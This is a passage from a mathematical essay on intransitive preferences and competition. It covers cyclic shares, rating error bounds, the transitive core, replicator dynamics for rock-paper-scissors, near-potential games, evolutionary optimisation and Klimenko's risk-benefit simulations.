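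The converse is false. Let a = 5, b = 3 and c = −0.1. A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3, and A beats C by 0.1, so the order is A, B, C. But T is 7.9, and the cyclic share is 20.8/34.01, or about 0.61. If instead a = 5 and b = c = 0.1, the options form a strict cycle, but the share is 0.36. The share measures how badly ratings fit the strengths, so a preference can be transitive and still be far from additive.

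Three options in a transitive order never have a share above two-thirds. If a and b are positive and c is negative, a positive T is less than a + b, and (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), which keeps the share below two-thirds. A negative T is smaller in size than c, which keeps the share below one-third. The other combinations of signs work the same way. The shopper's share of 0.76 alone therefore shows that her preferences form a cycle, but a share between one-third and two-thirds would not show whether they do.

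Ratings can give the wrong order even when a preference passes the test. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 5, and A beats C by 1. The cyclic share is 0.31. The order A, B, C requires no reversals, but the best-fitting ratings put B first, because B's large win over C raises its average advantage to 4/3, while A's is only 2/3.

With more than three options, we have to apply the test to each triangle separately. A low overall share doesn't guarantee transitivity, because a small cycle among three weak teams hardly affects the total if the rest of the league is well ordered. If every pair has a strength and every triangle has a share below one-third, the whole preference is transitive.

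Records that count only wins have a further peculiarity. When every pair has been compared, the squares of the cyclic part add up to the sum of the squared triangle sums divided by n. In a perfectly ordered league where each win counts as 1, every triangle sum has size 1, so the cyclic share is

(n − 2)/(3n).

The cyclic share is 1/9 for three teams and 0.30 for twenty. With twenty teams, it rises only to 0.34 if the bottom team beats the top one. So most of the cyclic share in such a record may come from scoring every win as 1, whatever the difference in ability.

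### How far the ratings can be wrong

Triangle sums also limit the error of the ratings in every single comparison. If no triangle sum exceeds ε in size, rating each of n options by its average advantage reproduces every strength to within

ε(n − 2)/n.

The proof starts from the difference between two average advantages. Because ρ(B,X) = −ρ(X,B),

r(A) − r(B) = (1/n) Σ [ρ(A,X) + ρ(X,B)], summed over all X.

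When X is A or B, the bracket equals ρ(A,B). For each of the other n − 2 options, the definition of the triangle sum T(A,B,X) = ρ(A,B) + ρ(B,X) + ρ(X,A) makes the bracket equal to ρ(A,B) − T(A,B,X). Adding everything up gives

ρ(A,B) − [r(A) − r(B)] = (1/n) Σ T(A,B,X), summed over the other n − 2 options.

None of these triangle sums exceeds ε in size, so their total divided by n cannot exceed ε(n − 2)/n.

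Suppose a buyer compares ten flats in pairs and no triangle sum exceeds $30. The ratings then reproduce each of her valuations to within $24. They also correctly rank every pair of flats that she values more than $24 apart, so any cycle includes at least one preference of $24 or less.

Ratings based on the average advantage can reach this bound. If A beats B by ε and every other pair ties, the ratings of A and B are ε/n and −ε/n, and the error in comparing them is ε − 2ε/n. Other ratings would spread the error more evenly, but the errors around a triangle must add up to its triangle sum, so at least one of them is a third of that sum or more. For the ten flats, a triangle sum of $30 means that any ratings are wrong by at least $10 for some pair. The largest error from the average advantage is therefore always less than three times the largest error from the best possible ratings.

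A price change doesn't alter these errors, because it adds the same differences to the strengths and to the ratings. Someone who knew the shopper's ratings at the old prices could adjust them for the new ones and still predict each strength to within 33 cents. That was accurate enough to predict her choices when each preference was worth a dollar, but it isn't now that two of them are worth 20 cents.

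### Merging cycles and withdrawing judgements

We can also remove cycles without reversing any strict preference. The transitive closure does this by adding preferences, so that x counts as at least as good as y whenever a chain of options leads from x to y, each at least as good as the next. In a cycle, a chain leads from every option to every other, so they all become tied. For the gourmets who couldn't rank the fast foods against each other or the delicacies against each other, the closure gives two groups of three tied dishes, with the delicacies on top.

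The closure works well when cycles stay within small groups. Otherwise, a single comparison can make all the options tie. In the league of 20, the upset makes all the teams tie. The same happens with the coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar. Each cup ties with the next, so all thousand cups are equally good under the closure, even though she prefers the first to the last.

Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, takes the opposite approach and withdraws the preferences that cycles call into question. He asks what an adviser who sees someone's cyclic preferences can safely conclude about what is better for her. In the transitive core, x is at least as good as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

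1. If z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y.
2. If y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

A strict cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x gives no basis for ranking any of the three options above another. For example, z is preferred to x and y is preferred to z, which undermines the preference for x over y. The transitive core treats the three options as incomparable, whereas the transitive closure treats them as equally good.

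Here is what four of the methods do with the league of 20 teams.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | The original order, with the upset reversed |
| Least-squares ratings, each win counting 1 | The top two teams tie, the bottom two tie, and the other 16 keep their places |
| Transitive closure | All 20 teams tie |
| Transitive core | Teams 2 to 19 keep their order; the top and bottom teams are incomparable with all the others |

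Nishimura supports his rule, the transitive core, by showing that it is the only rule that satisfies six requirements when there are at least four conceivable options. An adviser should conclude that x is at least as good as y only if the person likes x at least as much as y, and should accept any preference that isn't part of a cycle. The conclusions shouldn't depend on how the options are labelled, and reversing all the preferences should reverse all the conclusions. A conclusion about two options should still hold when other options are removed. If it holds when the two are considered with each third option separately, it should also hold in the full set.

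A person who notices only utility differences above a threshold has a preference called a semiorder. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the underlying utility order of a semiorder if the options vary continuously and the range of utilities is more than twice the threshold. Under these conditions, two options that the person cannot tell apart can be ranked by comparing each with a third, as with the cups of coffee.

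The core can also recover a judgement about time. In Nishimura's example, a person counts a payment as worth half as much if it comes one period later and a third as much if it comes two periods later. She is indifferent between $1 now and $2 in one period, and between $2 in one period and $4 in two, but she prefers $4 in two periods to $1 now. The core keeps a preference of this kind only if it holds when both payments are converted to their value at any one date. Valued now, the $4 is worth $1.33 and the $1 is worth $1. Valued one period from now, they are worth $2 each, and valued two periods from now, they are worth $4 and $3. The $4 is never worth less, so the core keeps that preference. It drops the two indifferences because which payment looks better depends on the date.

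The drawback of this caution is clearest with the tenant, who prefers flat C to A and A to B, but is indifferent between B and C. The core drops both of his strict preferences and replaces his indifference with a preference for C over B. That agrees with his underlying totals, but it leaves A unranked. If the adviser needs a complete ranking, she can look for the one whose choices from all menus are closest to the core's, as measured by the distance that Nishimura and Ok propose. That ranking ties C and A and puts B below them. She would then have no reason to recommend C over A, although he prefers C whenever he compares the two.

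### Limits of transitive preferences

Some intransitive preferences have transitive ones as close to them as we like. The tenant's is one of them, if closeness means similar strengths. Suppose that C beats A by 1, A beats B by 1, and C beats B by 1/n. The order is C, A, B for every n, but C's lead over B shrinks towards zero as n grows, and in the limit they tie, as they do for the tenant. No sequence of transitive preferences approaches a strict cycle. If all the strengths around the cycle are positive in the limit, they are all positive from some point in the sequence onwards, so the preferences from that point on contain the cycle and are intransitive too.

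The argument is less obvious when we know only the direction of each preference, and the options vary continuously, like bundles of goods. Write x ⪰ y for "x is at least as good as y". Chambers and colleagues use a standard definition, under which the preferences ⪰₁, ⪰₂, … converge to ⪰ if:

1. Whenever x ⪰ y, there are options xₙ and yₙ that approach x and y, with xₙ ⪰ₙ yₙ.
2. Whenever xₙ ⪰ₙ yₙ for infinitely many n, and these options approach x and y, then x ⪰ y.

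Birgit Grodal showed in 1974 that transitive preferences can converge in this sense to a preference with intransitive indifference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) describe her example in *Preference Identification*. A consumer's indifference curves, each of which joins bundles she finds equally good, all meet at the bundle M, half a unit of each of two goods. One curve might join M to (0.4, 0.7) and another might join M to (0.4, 0.6). She is indifferent between M and each of these bundles, but she prefers the first to the second because it has more of one good and the same amount of the other.

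Bending the curves inside a small circle around M so that they no longer meet makes the preference transitive, and only one curve still passes through M. As the circle shrinks, these transitive preferences converge to Grodal's. Unless a finite experiment offers M, some of them fit its results as well as Grodal's does, because a small enough circle contains none of the bundles that the consumer compared.

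A strict cycle cannot appear in such a limit. Suppose that each ⪰ₙ is complete and transitive, and that in the limit x ≻ y and y ≻ z, but z ⪰ x. By the first condition, there are options zₙ and xₙ approaching z and x, with zₙ ⪰ₙ xₙ. For each n, at least one of the following must then be true:

zₙ ⪰ₙ y or y ⪰ₙ xₙ.

If both were false, xₙ would be strictly better than y and y strictly better than zₙ. Transitivity would then make xₙ strictly better than zₙ, which contradicts zₙ ⪰ₙ xₙ. So one of the two statements holds for infinitely many n. By the second condition, z ⪰ y or y ⪰ x in the limit, and each contradicts what we assumed.

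The proof shows that strict preference is always transitive in the limit, which rules out the tenant's pattern as well as strict cycles. His pattern could arise from shrinking strengths because the strength of the preference for C over B shrank to zero while C remained strictly preferred. The first condition prevents this, since it allows B ⪰ C in the limit only if options near B were already at least as good as options near C along the way.

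Strict cycles are also easier to find by experiment than Grodal's violation. If a consumer's preferences are continuous and she has the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, she has the same cycle for any three bundles close enough to x, y and z. An experimenter can therefore detect the cycle without offering those exact bundles, whereas the failure of indifference in Grodal's example disappears when M is left out.

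## How long a changing intransitive system can follow a transitive one

A population that plays rock-paper-scissors can behave for a while like one with a plain hierarchy, because the rule that closes the cycle has little effect while one of the three types is rare. Weakening the intransitive part of the rules prolongs the resemblance only a little, since halving that part typically adds a fixed amount of time instead of doubling the total.

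To test whether a system shows near-transitive evolution in Klimenko's sense, we have to choose four things:

1. a transitive system, started from the same state;
2. a distance between states;
3. a tolerance d, the largest distance that still counts as close;
4. a time horizon, during which the distance must not exceed d.

A different choice of any of them can reverse the verdict. For populations, a convenient distance is the largest difference in any type's share.

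### Rock, paper and scissors over time

The standard model of a population under selection is the replicator equation, in which each type's share grows in proportion to its average advantage over the population. If x(A) is the share of type A,

dx(A)/dt = x(A) Σ ρ(A,B) x(B), summed over all types B.

The general equation subtracts the population's average payoff from the sum, but here that average is zero because every advantage is someone else's disadvantage. Cebra and Strang describe the equation as the infinite-population limit, which finite populations approximate when individuals reproduce or imitate one another according to their success. Klimenko uses the same equation, counting wins as 1 and losses as −1 and multiplying by a constant that sets the speed.

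Take a population of 90 per cent rock, 9 per cent paper and 1 per cent scissors. The growth rates are

rock: 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08
paper: 0.90 − 0.01 = +0.89
scissors: 0.09 − 0.90 = −0.81.

An observer would see paper spreading, rock slowly declining and scissors disappearing, as if paper beat rock and rock beat scissors in a plain hierarchy. Paper would then also beat scissors, and the growth rates would be +0.91 for paper, −0.08 for rock and −0.99 for scissors. Under the actual rules scissors beats paper, but both types are so rare that they seldom meet.

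The growth rate of scissors is paper's share minus rock's, so scissors start to grow once paper outnumbers rock. In the hierarchy they never do. Solving both sets of equations gives these shares, in the order rock, paper, scissors:

| Time | Rock-paper-scissors | Hierarchy | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.493, 0.506, 0.001 | 0.008 |
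| 4.7 | 0.090, 0.900, 0.010 | 0.086, 0.914, 0.000 | 0.014 |
| 7.1 | 0.010, 0.900, 0.090 | 0.008, 0.992, 0.000 | 0.092 |
| 14.3 | 0.090, 0.010, 0.900 | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 | 0.990 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the hierarchy describes the system well until about time 7.2. By then, the share of scissors has been growing for nearly five time units, but for most of that time it was too small to matter.

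In rock-paper-scissors, the three growth rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. The population therefore moves round a closed loop and returns to its starting shares after 21.4 time units. A finite population might not complete the loop, because scissors fall to 0.33 per cent at their lowest, which is less than one individual in a population of 200. If scissors die out at that point, paper takes over for good, as the hierarchy predicts.

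The choice of distance matters most when the cycles stay inside small groups. Suppose three strains of a microbe play rock-paper-scissors among themselves, and each beats every strain in a second group with strength 1. Whatever one strain gains from another in its own group leaves the group's total share X unchanged, so

dX/dt = X(1 − X).

This is also the equation for a single strain that beats a single rival. If we compare only the totals of the two groups, a transitive system reproduces the evolution exactly and forever, even though the strains inside the winning group keep cycling. Klimenko's other kind of nearly transitive system has cycles only between distant options. No choice of distance helps for that kind, and the resemblance lasts only while the population stays in a region without cycles.

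### A lower bound on the time

We can guarantee a minimum time for which the intransitive system follows the transitive one without solving the equations. Let the intransitive system in state x change at the rate F(x), and the transitive system in state y at the rate G(y). Suppose that F and G differ by at most η at any state, and that F has Lipschitz constant L, meaning F(x) and F(y) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and y.

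Both systems start from the same state, and the gap g between them then grows for two reasons. The laws differ, which adds at most η per unit of time. And once the states differ, even the same law would move them differently, which adds at most Lg. So

dg/dt ≤ Lg + η.

By Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about growth of this kind, the gap can't exceed the solution of the corresponding equation:

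g(t) ≤ (η/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance d shows that the two paths stay within d of each other until at least

t = (1/L) ln(1 + Ld/η).

For L = 0.1, η = 0.001 and d = 0.1, this is 10 × ln 11, or about 24 time units.

If we halve η, the guaranteed time rises to 10 × ln 21, or about 30 time units. Each halving of η adds at most (ln 2)/L, which is 6.9 time units here. To double the guarantee from 24 to 48, we would have to divide η by 12. The difference between the laws matters mainly at the beginning, when it opens the gap. The gap can then grow mostly by itself, doubling every 6.9 time units, so a gap that starts half as large is only one doubling behind. If L were zero, the guaranteed time would be d/η, or 100 time units, and halving η would double it.

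In the rock-paper-scissors example, the two laws differ only in the contests between paper and scissors, so the rates of change for paper and for scissors each differ by twice the product of the two types' shares. This difference is 0.0018 at the start and only falls along the path of the hierarchy, the only place where the proof requires it to be small. The Lipschitz constant is 2. For a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees 2.4 time units, a third of the true 7.2, because it assumes that the gap always grows as fast as possible. The true time also depends roughly logarithmically on η. Starting with 0.5 per cent scissors instead of 1 per cent halves η but delays the moment when the gap reaches 0.1 by only about 0.7 time units.

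Some systems pull neighbouring paths together. If the gap between two paths would shrink at a relative rate m when both follow the same law, it never exceeds η/m when their laws differ by η. With m = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the gap stays within 0.01. But a system that pulls paths together everywhere settles into a single state, so it can't keep cycling.

### Similar competitors

The cyclic part of a preference, what is left after subtracting the best-fitting ratings, is often small when the competitors resemble one another. Cebra and Strang describe each competitor by a list of traits, and let a performance function f(x,y) give the advantage of a competitor with traits x over one with traits y. Here is an example with two traits:

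f(x,y) = (x₁ − y₁) + (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

The first bracket rewards having more of trait 1 and is additive. The second is not: its sum around three competitors is twice the area of the triangle they form when we plot their traits on a plane. Place them at A = (k, 0), B = (0, k) and C = (−k, −k). Then

ρ(A,B) = k + k², ρ(B,C) = k + k², ρ(C,A) = −2k + k².

If k = 3, the strengths are 12, 12 and 3, which form a strict cycle. If k = 1, they are 2, 2 and −1, so A beats B, both beat C, and there is no cycle. The sum of squares is 6k² for the additive part and 3k⁴ for the cyclic part. Making the competitors ten times more alike, by dividing k by 10, therefore divides the additive sum by 100 and the cyclic sum by 10,000. At k = 0.1, the cyclic part makes up about half a per cent of the total sum of squares.

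The same happens with any sufficiently smooth performance function, because a smooth function looks linear from close up, and linear performance functions are additive. In Cebra and Strang's theorem, the competitors' traits are independent random draws from a distribution that concentrates around a point z, with a width κ that shrinks to zero. The expected squares of the additive part then shrink as κ², and those of the cyclic part as κ⁴ or faster, under three conditions:

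- The function f is bounded and twice differentiable where both competitors have traits z, and the error of its quadratic approximation near that point is no larger than a cubic polynomial. Functions with Lipschitz second derivatives qualify.
- Outliers are rare. The chance of drawing a competitor outside a certain ball around z must fall faster than κ⁴, while the radius of the ball shrinks faster than κ^(4/5).
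- The gradient of f at z is not zero, so some small change in traits gives an advantage over a competitor at z.

To get from these averages to an actual hierarchy, Cebra and Strang use the fact that three competitors are in a transitive order if their cyclic share is at most one-third. They choose a threshold that shrinks more slowly than κ⁴ but faster than κ², such as κ³. As κ falls, the cyclic squares almost certainly drop below the threshold, while the total almost certainly stays above three times the threshold. The probability that a fixed number of competitors form a hierarchy therefore tends to one. This step also requires that the traits don't bunch together much more tightly than κ. Nearly identical competitors have almost no advantage over one another, so even a tiny cyclic part could decide who wins.

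Requiring f to be smooth rules out some natural ways of scoring a contest. If f records only wins and losses, it jumps from −1 to 1 as one competitor overtakes another, however similar they are. The probability of winning can change smoothly in the same contest.

The condition on the gradient rules out more cases. Without its first bracket, the example would give A over B, B over C and C over A, each with strength k², which is a perfect cycle no matter how similar the three are. When the gradient is zero, the squares of the additive part also shrink at least as fast as κ⁴, so the cyclic part need not become small in comparison. The gradient is zero at an interior equilibrium, where no small change in traits brings an advantage and no trait has reached a limit. Cebra and Strang make the following predictions for the cyclic share.

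| Where the population concentrates | One trait | Several traits |
|---|---|---|
| At a limit of the traits, or away from equilibrium | Falls as κ⁴ | Falls as κ² |
| At an interior equilibrium | Falls as κ² | Cycles can persist |

With only one trait, a term like x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ becomes xy − xy = 0, so any cyclic part must come from smaller, higher-order terms.

Selection often makes populations more uniform, but it may also move them to the exception to the theorem. Cebra and Strang solve the replicator equation for a quadratic performance function and normally distributed traits. If the additive part has a single peak, the variances of the traits fall towards zero as 1/t. Meanwhile, the average trait moves to the point where the gradient vanishes, so if the traits interact, a fixed proportion of the competition remains cyclic. Mutation keeps the population from becoming uniform, but that proportion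 doesn't depend on how strong the mutation is. The theorem therefore applies best where selection pushes a trait to its limit, as it might with speed among runners.

Greater similarity between competitors also lengthens the guaranteed time, but only modestly relative to the speed of selection. In a population of width κ, advantages are proportional to κ, so selection slows as κ shrinks and L falls in proportion. The cyclic part and η are proportional to κ². If we measure time in units of 1/L to account for the slower selection, the guarantee is ln(1 + Ld/η), where Ld/η grows as 1/κ. Halving the differences between competitors therefore adds at most 0.7 of these units.

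### Games close to a potential game

We can get guarantees with no time limit if we care only about where a system ends up, not the path it takes. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) proves such results for games in which players keep revising their strategies. A potential game has a single function φ of everyone's strategies such that when any one player switches strategy, her payoff changes by exactly as much as φ.

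The function φ assigns a rating to each combination of strategies, and the test for whether it exists resembles the triangle test for ratings. Suppose players switch strategies one at a time until they are all back where they started. A game has a potential exactly when the switching players' gains and losses add up to zero over every such loop. In such a game, if players switch only when they gain, each switch raises φ, so they eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching alone.

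Candogan and colleagues define the distance between two games as the largest difference in what any player gains from any one switch of strategy. Finding the potential game closest to a given game is a convex optimisation problem, a kind that computers handle well. Suppose a game has h possible combinations of strategies and is at distance δ from a potential game. If randomly chosen players switch, one at a time, to a better strategy whenever they have one, then after a finite time they visit only combinations in which nobody can gain more than δh by switching.

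The proof considers players who never settle. They must eventually return to a combination they have left, after at most h switches, each of which was a gain for the player who switched. In the nearby potential game, the payoff changes from the same switches add up to zero. Each change differs between the two games by at most δ, so the actual gains add up to at most δh. Since every switch was a gain, no single gain can be larger than δh.

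The theorem's guarantee sometimes rules nothing out. In one of the paper's examples, δ is 2 and there are four combinations, so the theorem limits the remaining gains to 8, but no player in that game could ever gain more than 8 from a switch. The players do settle at the equilibrium, though the theorem alone doesn't establish this. With ten players and two strategies each, the number of combinations, h, is 1,024, so δ must be tiny for the theorem to rule anything out.

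The nearby game must have a potential, not just settle. In another of the paper's examples, two players, whom we'll call Ann and Ben, each choose A or B, and θ is a small positive number.

| | Ben plays A | Ben plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays A | Ann 0, Ben 1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
| Ann plays B | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ann θ, Ben 2 |

If both start at A, Ann switches to B, Ben follows her, and both stay there, because Ann would lose θ by going back. If θ is replaced with −θ, Ann goes back to A, Ben follows, Ann returns to B, and the cycle repeats forever. An arbitrarily small change in one payoff can therefore stop a game from settling. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the original game was far from having a potential. Its gains around the loop add up to 1 + 2 − θ + 1 = 4 − θ, so in any potential game the gain from at least one of the four switches must differ by about 1 or more.

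Bichler and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measured how close randomly generated games come to having a potential. Closeness fell as the number of players or actions grew. It was a good predictor of whether a game had an equilibrium without randomised strategies, and it also predicted whether players using no-regret learning would settle. No-regret learning is a family of methods that in the long run do at least as well on average as any fixed action would have done. A nearby potential game therefore tends to be least informative about large games.

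### Constant improvement over the current population

Under the replicator equation, a population always does better against its immediate predecessor, even while it is going round in a circle. Klimenko's proof is short. Let a(A) be type A's average advantage over the current population. After a short time dt, the share of A has changed by x(A)a(A)dt, so the new population's average advantage over the old one is

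Σ x(A) a(A)² dt, summed over all types A.

The sum can't be negative, and it is zero only if every type present does equally well. For the population that is 90 per cent rock, it is 0.90 × 0.08² + 0.09 × 0.89² + 0.01 × 0.81², or about 0.084 per unit of time.

If the opponent is always the original population, the population at time 4.7 has an average advantage of 0.79, and the one at time 7.1 still has 0.73. At time 14.3, when scissors dominate, the advantage is −0.73. That population would lose badly to the original one, even though every population along the way beat the one just before it.

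Additive preferences rule this out. If each type has a rating, the population's average rating rises at a rate equal to the variance of the ratings, and a gain against the current population is an equal gain against every other group, including the ancestors. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent changes from moment to moment, and the gains don't accumulate.

Transitive and intransitive systems can look alike from the inside. *Mixing, entropy and competition* (Klimenko, 2012) describes transitive competition with mutation as settling quickly near an equilibrium and then drifting slowly towards greater competitiveness. Someone who compares each generation only with the last could see the same steady progress in an intransitive system that will eventually reverse it.

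Klimenko uses the term "hidden degradation" for a loss of competitiveness that builds up unnoticed. He describes manufacturers of industrial turbines who cut the safety margins of their components to gain efficiency. Buyers see that each design is more efficient than the last, but hardly notice that it is also slightly more sensitive to fuel and servicing. After many such steps, a small change of fuel can make the newest turbine fail and let another technology replace it. A manufacturer who foresees this and keeps the old margins will probably go out of business first. This example has no data behind it, but it shows how such a cycle could escape notice, because every comparison buyers make favours the newer design.

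### When evolution maximises something

Evolution can be relied on to improve a population in the long run, in some fixed sense, only if every successful change raises the same quantity. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, give the exact condition. Let w(X,E) be the growth rate of a rare type with strategy X in environment E. The environment includes everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, and so depends on which type is already common. Evolution maximises some quantity v(X) exactly when there are functions v and e such that

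w(X,E) and v(X) + e(E) always have the same sign.

Whether a strategy can spread must depend on only two numbers, one describing the strategy and the other describing the environment.

Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, require that maximising v predict the outcome whichever strategies are available. Without this requirement the idea would be trivial, since anyone who already knows the outcome can construct a function that peaks there. When only two strategies are available, the requirement implies that Y can invade a population of X exactly when v(Y) exceeds v(X).

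The function v thus ranks strategies by which can invade which. No such ranking exists, and evolution maximises nothing, if invasions form even one rock-paper-scissors cycle, if two strategies can each invade the other and so coexist, or if each can keep the other out. Gyllenberg and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity conditions, these are essentially the only obstacles, provided that we also count cycles in which some invaders neither increase nor decline.

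One of their models does have such a quantity. Each year, a population multiplies by a × f^b, where f falls from 1 towards 0 as crowding increases, a is the number of offspring without crowding, and b measures how sensitive the population is to crowding. Suppose one type has a = 8 and b = 3. If its numbers settle, f is 0.5, because 8 × 0.5³ = 1. A second type with a = 4 and b = 1 would double every year at that level of crowding, so it invades. It then grows until f = 0.25, where the first type shrinks to an eighth of its numbers each year.

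The second type wins even though it has half as many offspring in good conditions. Evolution in this model maximises ln(a)/b, which is 0.69 for the first type and 1.39 for the second. The invasion also lowers f from 0.5 to 0.25, which makes life harder for everyone. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that whenever evolution maximises a property of strategies, it also minimises a measure of how good the environment is, until only the types that can cope with the worst attainable conditions remain. They call that measure a pessimisation principle.

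Textbooks often assume that evolution maximises the population growth rate, r, or the expected number of offspring over a lifetime, R₀. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) credit Mylius and Diekmann with first showing, in 1995, that whether evolution maximises r or R₀ depends on how crowding and competitors affect a rare type's growth. For example, evolution maximises r if crowding raises every individual's death rate by the same amount, whatever its type, age or condition. If crowding mainly kills the young, it affects types with different life histories differently, so evolution need not maximise r.

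Gyllenberg and colleagues consider such quantities exceptional, but they explain why biologists who assume one exists often predict well. A strategy that no other can invade has the highest growth rate in the environment it creates. A biologist who measures that environment and treats it as fixed can therefore find the strategy by maximising growth rate, even if the full system contains cycles. The method stops working when the environment changes, so it is of little use for predicting how a species will evolve under new fishing rules or a warmer climate.

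## Simulations of competing populations

A simulated population with intransitive rules can improve steadily for a long time, as if climbing a ranking, then suddenly collapse. In other simulations, cycles fade because selection makes competitors alike, or rarely form because mutants resemble their parents. Simulations like these can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, but not how common that outcome is in nature or in markets, because the modeller chose the rules.

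### A model of risk and benefit

Klimenko simulates a population in which each competitor has a benefit and a risk. If A exceeds B by Δb in benefit and by Δq in risk, the strength of A against B is

ρ(A,B) = Δb − Δq × erf(|Δq|/ε), with ε = 1.

The error function, erf, rises smoothly from 0 when the two risks are equal towards 1 when they are far apart, so small differences in risk hardly matter. A difference of 0.1 counts as only 0.011, but a difference of 1 counts as 0.84. Klimenko justifies the discount by arguing that people typically know the benefit of a choice, which is an average, more accurately than its risk.

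The rule produces strict cycles. Suppose a competitor changes in steps, each adding 0.1 to its risk and 0.05 to its benefit. Each new version beats the one before it by 0.039. After five steps, however, the benefit has grown by 0.25 and the difference in risk counts as 0.26, so the original narrowly beats the newest version. After ten steps, the original wins by 0.34.

In each contest, the loser copies the winner's risk and benefit, with a random mutation. Most mutations push both values towards zero. The simulation doesn't allow high benefit with low risk, so competitors at the edge of the permitted region can gain benefit only by accepting more risk.

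Whatever its starting state, the population settled within about 20 steps into a distribution that then changed only slowly. Benefit and risk rose together until the population collapsed to low benefit and low risk, then both rose again. These cycles had two periods, about 100 steps and about 30 steps.

Klimenko also ran a transitive version without the discount, where ρ(A,B) = Δb − Δq, so each competitor's rating is its benefit minus its risk. That population quickly reached an equilibrium and stayed there. Klimenko (2013) explains this result in *Complex competitive systems and competitive thermodynamics* with a theorem that the population converges to a single equilibrium if the rules are transitive and no mutant is better than its parent.

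Whether collapses occur under intransitive rules also depends on how competitors mutate. The same review describes mutations that only make a competitor worse, through a chain of many small, independent steps. With such mutations, even an intransitive population settles into an equilibrium.

### Two copies of one population

An earlier version of the model, in *Entropy and equilibria in competitive systems* (2014), allows a more direct comparison. A population of 10,000 competitors evolved under the intransitive rule

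ρ(A,B) = Δb − (Δq)³

for 410 steps. Klimenko then continued the simulation from that state in two ways, once with the same rule and once with the transitive rule

ρ(A,B) = Δb − Δq/3.

The two copies climbed in much the same way until they reached the highest ratings by the transitive rule. The transitive copy stayed there, and the other collapsed. At step 590, their ratings had nearly the same distribution, so it would have been hard to tell from that snapshot alone which one was prone to collapse.

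The match is so close partly because of Klimenko's choice of transitive rule. In this version, benefit can't exceed the cube root of risk, so the best permitted competitor under the transitive rule has a risk and benefit of 1. Under the intransitive rule, it loses to a cautious competitor with a risk of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.46, because its lead of 0.54 in benefit is smaller than 0.73, the cube of the 0.9 difference in risk. The transitive copy therefore stops climbing close to where the intransitive copy becomes vulnerable. If the transitive rule had counted risk in full instead of dividing it by three, its best competitor would have had a risk of 0.19, and the transitive copy would have stopped climbing much earlier.

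### Why the calm phases look transitive

Klimenko observes that the later model resembles a transitive system between collapses, but he doesn't identify the ranking it seems to follow. The formula suggests a ranking by benefit. For small differences, erf(|Δq|) is nearly proportional to |Δq|, so the risk term shrinks with the square of the difference in risk. If the differences in benefit and risk both fall to a tenth, the risk term falls to about a hundredth. Among similar competitors, the population should therefore behave almost as if benefit alone decided every contest.

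A ranking by benefit is transitive, but it differs from the ranking by "benefit minus risk" in Klimenko's transitive version. The competitor that keeps adding 0.1 to its risk and 0.05 to its benefit rises when ranked by benefit and falls when ranked by "benefit minus risk". Klimenko's comparison fits this inference. He calculated how each competitor would do against the current population under the intransitive rule and under "benefit minus risk", and the results differed considerably even in a calm phase.

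Ranking by benefit stops working when a competitor appears whose risk is so far below everyone else's that the difference in risk counts almost in full. Mutations can produce such a competitor because they mostly reduce both risk and benefit, and a few mutations in the 2014 version were large. Once this competitor starts winning, the losers copy it, and the population collapses.

Klimenko suggests that this mechanism may contribute to economic cycles, as investors take on more and more risk to keep up their returns. The simulation shows that the mechanism could produce booms and collapses, but it uses no economic data.

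### An index of intransitivity

Klimenko proposes an index, Ω, to measure how far a population currently is from being transitive. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Give each competitor A a score R\*(A), equal to the share of the population that it beats minus the share that beats it.
2. Rank the competitors by R\*, and suppose that this ranking decided every contest. Calculate the score that each competitor would then have, R\*\*(A).
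3. Take the typical difference between the two scores, with x(A) as A's share of the population:

Ω = √( Σ x(A) (R\*(A) − R\*\*(A))² ), summed over all competitors A.

Klimenko's formula also allows for some competitors entering contests more often than others. If the current preferences are transitive, ranking by R\* reproduces them, so the two scores match and Ω is zero.

For the population of 90 per cent rock, 9 per cent paper and 1 per cent scissors, the two scores are the growth rates in rock-paper-scissors and in the plain hierarchy. They differ by 0.02 for paper, 0.18 for scissors and 0 for rock. Ω is only 0.02, because scissors' victories over paper, the only results that contradict the ranking, are rare. Ω is about 0.54 if the three shares are almost equal, but if they are exactly equal, all three types score zero and Ω is also zero, even though the cycle is perfect. Klimenko avoids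 such ties by making small random changes to the weights.

In the risk-and-benefit simulation, Ω stayed low most of the time and rose before the collapse, as the population approached its highest benefit. Klimenko concludes that a rising Ω is a sign of imminent catastrophe. But he gives no threshold for the warning, and he doesn't count false alarms or measure how many steps before the collapse the warning comes.

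Other systems can reverse without such a warning. As the rock-paper-scissors population cycles, each type in turn makes up more than 90 per cent of the population. Yet Ω never rises above about 0.04, because at least one type is always rare. When Ω is low, few current contests contradict a ranking, but that ranking may not last.

No one appears to have tested Ω as a warning of collapse outside Klimenko's model. *Complexity and intransitivity in technological development* (Klimenko, 2014) presents an example of intransitive competition between major car manufacturers, but finding a cycle among firms is easier than testing the warning. A researcher would need to know which firm would beat which in every pair to calculate Ω, then track Ω over time and compare it with later collapses.

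### Selection that makes competitors alike

According to Cebra and Strang's theorem, similar competitors tend to form a hierarchy if small changes in their traits have small effects on the outcome. Their simulations test whether selection makes competitors similar enough for this to happen. Each simulation starts with a varied population. In every generation, the competitors play one another, the more successful ones are more likely to have children, and the children replace the whole population. Each child inherits its parent's traits with a small random change.

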